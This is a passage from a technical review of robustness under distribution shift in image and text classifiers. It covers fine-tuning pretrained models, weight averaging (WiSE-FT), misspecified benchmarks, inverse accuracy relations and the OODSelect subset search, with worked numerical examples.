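Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness (ρ) after every pass through the fine-tuning data instead of only at the end. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In each case, ρ rose to a peak and then declined. Networks trained from scratch stayed close to the accuracy trend line throughout.

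By the time training converged, effective robustness (ρ) had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Its peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more diverse pretraining data. An extra round of training on ImageNet between pretraining and the final task lowered the peak by about one point.

As ρ declined, the models' ID and OOD accuracies both kept rising, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. Stopping when ρ peaked would therefore give a model with a higher ρ but lower accuracy on both tests.

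The study also tested Mania and Sra's conjecture that models deviate from the accuracy-on-the-line trend when they make different mistakes from other models. When its effective robustness was highest, the best JFT-pretrained network correctly classified 237, or about 10%, of the ImageNet test images that every standard model got wrong. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 8% of them. Both networks also misclassified many images that weaker models got right. After fine-tuning, the JFT-pretrained network's mistakes resembled those of standard models. But a fine-tuned CLIP model with almost no effective robustness still made unusual mistakes, so making different mistakes is not sufficient for high effective robustness.

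Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep ρ high during fine-tuning. ρ may decline because fine-tuning makes a network forget what it learned in pretraining. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not preserve any more ρ. Keeping the original 1,000 output classes or changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either. Training on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images did raise ρ, but it lowered the accuracy the network could reach.

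The experiment with hard examples is the closest of these to CVaR, which also concentrates on high-loss examples. However, the researchers chose the examples in advance using a published difficulty score, whereas CVaR reselects them as the model changes. The outcome resembles that of the robust objectives that gained some ρ on other tests but lost ID accuracy.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

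Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple procedure that keeps much of the robustness CLIP loses when it is tuned for higher ImageNet accuracy. When OpenAI fitted a new linear classifier to CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose from 70.1% to 75.9%. The logit line predicts 75.8% at the new ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness (ρ) fell from about +5.9 points to +0.1. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.2%.

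The procedure, called WiSE-FT, has two steps. The first is ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the zero-shot model's weights θ₀ into new weights θ₁ by minimizing the average loss on the task's training set. The second averages the two sets of weights, number by number:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The interpolated model is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, which was close to the best value across a range of experiments. The interpolated model is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the originals.

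Weight averaging raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points over earlier fine-tuned CLIP models and raised accuracy on the five shifted test sets by 4 to 6 points. It also beat the zero-shot model under shift by 1 to 9 points. With BASIC, a larger model of the same type, it raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning but raised average accuracy under shift by 2 to 11 points. Such a small ImageNet gain can't account for the gain under shift, so nearly all of the gain under shift is effective robustness.

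Wortsman and colleagues also applied the method with α = 0.5 to six shifts outside the main ImageNet group. The table gives the gain over ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, which is relative robustness (τ):

| Shift | τ |
|---|---|
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | +3.5 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, camera traps | +6.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | +23.2 |

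ID performance never fell by more than 0.3 points and often rose, so random guessing can't explain the gains. FMoW-WILDS is notable because Miller and colleagues had found that fine-tuned networks stayed on the ordinary line there.

It is surprising that averaging works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two separately trained networks usually gives one no better than an untrained network. Here the second network started from the first one's weights, and accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between the two sets of weights. It is not known why averaging also improves OOD accuracy. If only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, which seems to help because the models make different mistakes.

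Wortsman and colleagues report that small changes in learning rate and other settings can greatly alter a fine-tuned model's OOD accuracy, and that the best settings can't be identified from ID accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues found that the rise and fall of ρ was insensitive to such details, but they studied different models and looked at the general course of the effect rather than its final size. A comparison of a robust objective with ERM on a pretrained model still requires tuning both with equal care, because otherwise a difference caused by the settings may look like an effect of the objective.

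*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes on partly masked images, then averages the resulting weights with those of the zero-shot model. The paper also trains a fine-tuned model to imitate the averaged one. The imitating model clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than the paper's own method, especially on OOD data.

Researchers have since used weight averaging in language models to recover another property that further training can erode, the variety of a model's answers to mathematics problems. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which does not concern distribution shift, averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint. The resulting model combined the early checkpoint's varied answers with the late checkpoint's higher accuracy on a single attempt.

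Weight averaging uses no worst-case loss and no information about the shift. It raises ρ because the zero-shot model already has a high ρ. For a network trained from scratch, θ₀ would be random and contain nothing useful to preserve.

### Failures that pretraining can and cannot fix

Does pretraining make a robust objective unnecessary? In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry distinguish two reasons why a fine-tuned model can fail on shifted data. The shifted data may contain something that the task's training set lacks, such as night photographs when all the training photographs show daylight. Or the training set may be biased, for example because most of its cats were indoors and most of its dogs outdoors, even though the shifted data contains nothing new.

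They prove a result for logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w. Suppose the training inputs never vary in some directions, and the average loss has a minimum. Then gradient descent from the starting weights w_init ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init in the directions where the training inputs never vary)

where w* depends only on the training data. The reason is that each step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. If every training input is zero in some direction, no step can change the weight there.

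A classifier might have one weight for an animal's shape, one for the background and one for a feature that is present only at night. If all the training photographs show daylight, the night feature is always zero, so its weight stays at its initial value, which is arbitrary in a new model but may be useful in a pretrained one. Training sets the other two weights to the same final values wherever they started. Pretraining can therefore help at night, but it can't stop the classifier from relying on the background.

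This matches what Andreassen and colleagues found. The benefit of pretraining vanished at convergence on ImageNetV2, which contains the same kind of photographs as ImageNet, but some of the benefit remained on ImageNet-R, which contains images that ImageNet mostly lacks.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, which they compared with 78 models trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had a large ρ on ImageNet-Sketch, but the highest ρ on ImageNetV2 was 1.8 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

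They then built four artificial shifts from ImageNet. Two tested models only on kinds of images seen in training. In one of these, a colour tint was correlated with certain classes in training but not in testing, and in the other, only the class frequencies changed. The other two shifts used test images that were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP and another pretrained network had almost no effective robustness on the first two shifts and a substantial amount on the last two. Making the bias in the training set stronger or weaker did not change this. The baseline for each shift came from a single network at different stages of training, which is less reliable than a line fitted to many different models.

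Real shifts usually mix both kinds of failure. The researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from shifted ones, then used it to divide ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R into images that looked like ImageNet photographs and images that did not. The rule seemed to hold for these shifts too.

"New" here means new to the task's training set. A sketch can be unlike anything in ImageNet and still resemble millions of images in CLIP's pretraining data. The benefit that Cohen-Wang and colleagues call extrapolation may therefore come from coverage in the pretraining data, as it did in the 2024 experiment on renditions.

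### Robust objectives on top of pretraining

The linear model also gives a reason to combine pretraining with DRO, since each would correct a failure that the other can't. The gradients of reweighting methods such as CVaR and group DRO are still combinations of the same training inputs. In the example, group DRO could reduce the weight on the background, but it would not change the pretrained weight for the night feature.

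Group DRO's gains on CelebA required strong regularization or early stopping, but regularization can also erase what a model learned in pretraining. In the linear model, a ridge-type penalty gradually pulls every weight towards zero, including the one that pretraining supplied for the night feature. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights would avoid this problem. Weight averaging also moves the fine-tuned weights back towards the pretrained ones, and may work partly for a similar reason.

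Tests with pretrained networks also suggest that group DRO helps when group labels identify the bias, but not when the test domains are missing from training. It had a large lead on Waterbirds after ImageNet pretraining, but gained nothing over ERM in DomainBed. Adversarial fine-tuning also did not lift pretrained language models above the trend in question answering.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with interventions designed to stop a model from exploiting biases, and found that this could produce models with the benefits of both. They also tried removing the bias from the data instead of changing the objective. On CelebA's hair-colour task, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 carefully balanced examples was more robust than one fine-tuned on the entire dataset. A set that small would be far too narrow to train a network from scratch, but the model had already been pretrained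 on varied data.

These results don't show whether DRO would add anything to CLIP on a shift like ImageNetV2, where nobody has identified the groups. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned with an ordinary average loss before averaging the weights. A direct test would fine-tune the same CLIP model with ERM and with DRO, average each result with the zero-shot weights, and compare the two at equal ImageNet accuracy. Comparing a DRO model only with ordinary fine-tuning would be too weak a test, because weight averaging already improves on ordinary fine-tuning without extra training.

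## Studies of how the choice of test data creates or hides the line

A benchmark can hide the advantage of a robust objective. Suppose an ERM model uses the background of a photograph to recognize the animal in it, while a model trained with a robust objective ignores the background. If the background also helps predict the animal in the test photographs, the ERM model will score higher, even though the robust objective worked as intended. In two papers, Olawale Salaudeen and his coauthors argue that many standard benchmarks have this problem.

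### Benchmarks on which spurious features still help

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* introduces the idea of a misspecified benchmark. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes this as a benchmark on which models that use every correlation in the training data still generalize well to the out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

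The article gives the example of a lung X-ray dataset in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that learned to rely on the tube could miss untreated patients. A test set from a second hospital would not reveal this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes.

An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives a condition for a test to reveal the problem. The correlations between labels and non-causal features must reverse in the OOD data, or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

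An invented example shows how far a spurious correlation must shift before ignoring it improves test accuracy. A classifier has two features, both with a noise variance of 1. The core feature has class centres at ±1 in all data. The spurious feature has class centres at ±1 in the training data and ±b in the test data, where a negative b means that the correlation has reversed. The best classifier for the training data weights both features equally, and its probit accuracy on the test data is (1 + b)/√2. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature has a probit accuracy of 1 for every b.

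| Spurious feature in the test data | Equal weights (ERM) | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training, b = 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Slightly weaker, b = 0.8 | 89.8% | 84.1% |
| Uninformative, b = 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Reversed, b = −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate at b = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Above that value, a robust objective that completely removed the spurious feature would give lower accuracy than ERM on the shifted data, by 5.7 points at b = 0.8.

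In this example, putting more weight on the spurious feature raises ID accuracy. At b = 0.8 it also raises OOD accuracy over most of the range, so models that differ in this weight form a rising trend line. At b = 0 and b = −1 it lowers OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

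A clear rising line is therefore a sign that a benchmark is misspecified for this purpose. The lack of a line is weaker evidence that a benchmark is suitable, because accuracies can scatter for other reasons, as they may on Camelyon17-WILDS.

When the line falls, effective robustness (ρ) can be zero even for a model that improves OOD accuracy. At b = 0, the classifier that uses only the core feature beats ERM by 8.1 points OOD, so its relative robustness (τ) is +8.1. But if the baseline includes ERM models that put less weight on the spurious feature, perhaps because they trained for a shorter time, the core-feature classifier lies on the same falling curve as they do, and its ρ is zero. On such a shift, τ is the better measure of what the objective achieved.

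Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. They list the few datasets that meet their conditions, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones. According to Stanford HAI, they also applied their framework to Civil Comments, a collection of 2 million public comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too.

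Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label, clearly meets the condition. In two of its domains, the colour indicates the right label for 90% and 80% of the digits, and in the third it indicates the wrong label for 90%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its baseline algorithms had high accuracy in the first two domains and poor accuracy in the third.

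DRO can still do poorly on a well-specified test. Group DRO with the first two domains as its groups guards against every mixture of the two, but the colour is right for 80% to 90% of the digits in all of them, so relying on it still lowers the worst-case loss. The 2022 study also tried adding a training domain. Accuracy in the reversed domain remained far below that in the others when the colour in the added domain was mostly right, but the gap nearly closed when it was mostly wrong. As in the Gaussian model, the training data had to contain information about the shift.

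### Falling and curved relations in earlier studies

Before the misspecification paper, several groups had found relations between ID and OOD accuracy that fall or bend. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues responded to a large survey by Wenzel and colleagues. The survey had found rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines with low OOD accuracy and datasets with no clear trend, but no falling lines. Teney and colleagues suspected that it had missed falling lines because of its choice of models.

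They tested this on Camelyon17-WILDS with ten networks of the same design, pretrained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ERM models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalizes copies whose outputs respond to the features in similar ways. The penalty pushes the copies to rely on different features, so their accuracies cover a wider range.

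For nearly every pretrained network, the ERM models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although their ID accuracies differed little. The models from the second method extended this pattern and made it obvious. They also showed a rising trend next to the falling one, which suggests that OOD accuracy peaks and then declines as the model fits the ID data more closely.

When Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared and the points formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Using many architectures does not solve the problem, because different architectures often behave alike and differences between networks can hide the pattern within each one.

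The researchers found inverse relations between ID and OOD performance, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv, a dataset of research papers from different years, the training pass with the best ID accuracy was often not the one with the best OOD accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues, however, had compared finished networks of many designs on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy rises with average accuracy. So the direction of the relation can depend on which models a study includes, and perhaps on how it measures OOD performance.

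Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied shifts that change only the proportions of two subpopulations. They trained 500 ERM models per dataset, with about 90% of the training examples from the majority and 10% from the minority, and tested them on an equal mixture. This gives

ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

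Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the ID test set and 50% of the OOD test set. If a change to a model raises majority accuracy by 2 points and lowers minority accuracy by 6, ID accuracy rises by 1.2 points and OOD accuracy falls by 2. With these proportions, ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions whenever the minority loses between one and nine times as much accuracy as the majority gains.

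Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy and found that the models fell on a precise curve, which they call a moon shape. Along part of it, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. The curve persisted across architectures and training durations, in models trained from scratch, and with training methods designed for distribution shift. It was more pronounced on datasets with spurious correlations, such as Waterbirds, than on datasets where one subpopulation was merely rare. In controlled experiments, strengthening the spurious correlation in the training data bent the curve further.

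A straight baseline gives misleading values of ρ on such a curve, as it would on ImageNet-A. Liang and colleagues also found that methods based on agreement between models overestimate OOD accuracy when the data contain spurious correlations. This may help explain why the agreement method ranked models poorly on Waterbirds in ODP-Bench.

### Label noise and nuisance features

Sanyal and colleagues identified another cause of a falling line. In their first experiment, networks had to tell whether a coloured digit was below five. The researchers mislabelled some training digits and trained until the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The test set had no wrong labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With few wrong labels in training, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but with more, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

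The second experiment used satellite images in which the researchers had created a correlation between the region and the label. They trained more than 400 networks and compared three conditions:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Imperfect, for example because of early stopping | Positive but weaker |

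On these datasets, a spurious correlation alone was not enough to make the line fall. The networks also had to memorize wrong labels.

Their theorem describes a linear classifier whose inputs consist of signal features, which determine the label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features. The theorem needs three conditions. The classifier must put noticeable weight on nuisance features, the shift must on average push against those weights, and the classifier's scores must not be so large that the push is too weak to change its answers. An input that the classifier assigns to the positive class then gets the opposite answer after the shift with probability at least

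1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k · (m·g − C/k)² / (2·s²·M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features in use, and m and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. The number g measures how strongly the shift pushes against the weights, s is the random spread of the shift in each feature, and C is the classifier's highest score.

With m = 0.1, M = 0.2, g = 0.5, s = 1 and C = 20, the guaranteed error rate on these inputs is 46% for 500 nuisance features and almost 100% for 1,000. Memorizing wrong labels makes a classifier use more nuisance features to distinguish the mislabelled examples from the rest. More training data can worsen this effect, because at a fixed rate of label noise it contains more wrong labels to memorize. In a simulation with label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

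This theorem differs from the Gaussian model in its condition on the direction of the shift. In the Gaussian model, the shift is almost perpendicular to the classifier. Sanyal and colleagues think a shift is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular in practice, and they extend their result to mixtures of shifts in different directions.

Label noise is a particular risk for CVaR because mislabelled examples tend to have high losses. CVaR therefore concentrates on them and may lead the network to memorize them sooner. Sanyal and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that early stopping or strong regularization would help.

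### Searching for examples that reverse the line

These studies all looked for unusual models or datasets. The second paper by Salaudeen and coauthors, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead starts from ordinary benchmarks. It uses a search method called OODSelect to test whether a rising line for the whole test set hides a falling one for part of it.

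The method starts with a large number of models trained on the same ID data, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset. It records which OOD examples each model classifies correctly. It then looks for a subset of S examples on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

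corr(Φ⁻¹(acc_ID), Φ⁻¹(acc_s)) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The first term is the Pearson correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. Only the choice of test examples changes, while the models and their ID accuracies stay the same.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied this to seven OOD test sets. They counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal of the line. The table shows the largest subset of each test set that met this threshold, along with the correlation on an equal number of the most often misclassified examples.

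| OOD test set | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.54 |
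| VLCS, everyday objects | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Terra Incognita, camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.19 |

All seven full test sets have a strong positive correlation, so they would count as misspecified under the earlier paper's criterion. On smaller subsets, the correlation was often strongly negative, and it was −0.99 on 30,000 of the chest X-rays.

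In the X-ray task, a model decides whether an image shows any abnormal finding. The models trained on four public collections, and the OOD images came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Images without a finding made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the whole test set, so a difference in class balance does not explain the reversal. Pleural conditions (diseases of the lining around the lungs) were more common in the subset, at 68% compared with 61%. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the region around the heart).

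The researchers looked through the Terra Incognita images and found that those OODSelect left out tended to resemble the training data, such as daylight photographs with a bobcat in the centre. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. When the researchers used vision and language models to describe such differences automatically, the results were inconsistent.

### Whether selection alone explains the reversal

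One objection to OODSelect is that it picks examples based on which models get them wrong. Among a hundred thousand examples, some will favor the weaker models by chance, and a subset of those will show a falling line even without a systematic effect.

Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by dividing the models into three groups. They use 60% of the models to search for the subset, 20% to choose among the results, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations. A reversal caused by chance errors in the first group would disappear in the last. Related architectures could still share errors, so they also ran a test in which the two groups had no architecture family in common, with ResNets in one and vision transformers in the other, for instance. On the chest X-rays, the correlation became weaker but stayed negative.

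These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the X-ray and CivilComments results. The evidence is weaker for other datasets. For PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17, the Pearson correlation is negative, but the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues nevertheless state that their conclusions do not change with rank correlation.

The comparison with hard examples raises a similar doubt. According to the paper, the most misclassified examples have a correlation near zero, which would show that the selected examples are not just difficult. This is clearly true for CivilComments. On VLCS, however, the correlation is −0.23 for the hardest 800 examples and −0.33 for the selected 800, with standard errors of almost 0.2. At hospital 5, the 2,500 hardest examples have a rank correlation of −0.74, far lower than the +0.26 of the selected ones.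 Many of the smallest hard subsets have a correlation of exactly zero, which is what one would expect if no model got any of the examples right.

The size of a subset also overstates how many examples favour the weaker models. For example, suppose two models are tested on 1,000 images. Both are right on 400 and both are wrong on 200, while only the stronger model is right on 300 and only the weaker model is right on 100. The stronger model's accuracy is therefore 70%, and the weaker model's is 50%. Removing the 300 images that only the stronger model gets right leaves 700, on which its accuracy is 57% and the weaker model's is 71%. The weaker model is then more accurate on a subset containing 70% of the test set, although only 10% of the images favour it. Similarly, the 55,000 chest X-rays could contain many images that favour neither kind of model.

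Wrong test labels are another possible cause. In a two-class task, a model that predicts the true class 95% of the time scores 5% on mislabelled images, while one that predicts it 70% of the time scores 30%. This pattern would also appear in held-out models. The results for zero-shot models like CLIP count against this explanation. Those with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate on the selected examples (correlations between 0.62 and 1.00), which would be surprising if most of the labels were wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating these correlations as evidence that such models are robust, because the models may have been trained on these public datasets.

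The controls show that some benchmarks contain large subsets on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. They do not establish that spurious correlations are the cause in each case, because only the X-rays came with the clinical and demographic records needed to check what the selected examples have in common.

### Average accuracy in real use

Defenders of the trend line can reply that people deploy models on whole populations, not on subsets selected by an algorithm. The line also appears under several shifts that nobody designed to produce it, including the later satellite images of FMoW-WILDS. Teney and colleagues grant that shifts severe enough to make a background indicate a different class might be rare. Sanyal and colleagues had to add a regional correlation and a lot of label noise to the satellite images before the line sloped downward.

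Salaudeen and colleagues argue, against a related view, that a correlation can be spurious even if it holds in aggregate. They say it can persist in both the training and the test data because both reflect the same historical bias, such as the one between occupation and gender. A model that uses the correlation will do well on average and still harm the people the correlation doesn't fit.

Both sides can be right about the same data. A hospital that wants the fewest errors over all its chest X-rays should choose the model with the highest ID accuracy, since the correlation on the full test set is 0.85, but that model may be a bad choice for the patients in the selected subset. The trend line describes average accuracy under many real shifts, so it may not hold for a particular group.

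### Consequences for tests of robust objectives

The criticism weakens the DomainBed result most, because three of the DomainBed datasets, PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, have strong rising trends. Group DRO did not beat ERM in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. This is still evidence about average accuracy on such data, but it is little evidence about whether group DRO reduces a model's reliance on spurious features.

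The work of Teney and colleagues casts doubt on studies that choose models by ID accuracy, as TableShift did. Where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, this rule discards the models with the best OOD accuracy. Each TableShift task would need to be checked for this inverse relation to know how much the rule mattered.

The criticism affects other findings less. Adversarial training brought no clear gain on ImageNetV2, whether or not ImageNetV2 is a good test for spurious correlations. Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA fit the criticism well, because those tests penalize spurious features. But misspecification cannot explain why CVaR had no reliable advantage over ERM in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which included Waterbirds.

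Nobody appears to have published a test of DRO on the subsets that OODSelect found. Salaudeen and colleagues varied architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters but list no DRO objectives, and they leave better methods to future work. The closest recent result is *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which reports gains over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. Its method also trains on a small number of unlabelled examples from the target domain, which provide information about the shift that CVaR and group DRO lack.

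The code and subsets are public, so the missing test would be fairly easy to run, but it would need a careful baseline. The subsets consist of examples that accurate ERM models do badly on, so a DRO model might score higher simply because its ID accuracy is lower. On Terra Incognita, some models are near or below chance on the selected images, and a model below chance would improve by guessing at random. A fair comparison would use newly trained ERM models with the same ID accuracy as the DRO models and also report accuracy on the OOD examples outside the subset.
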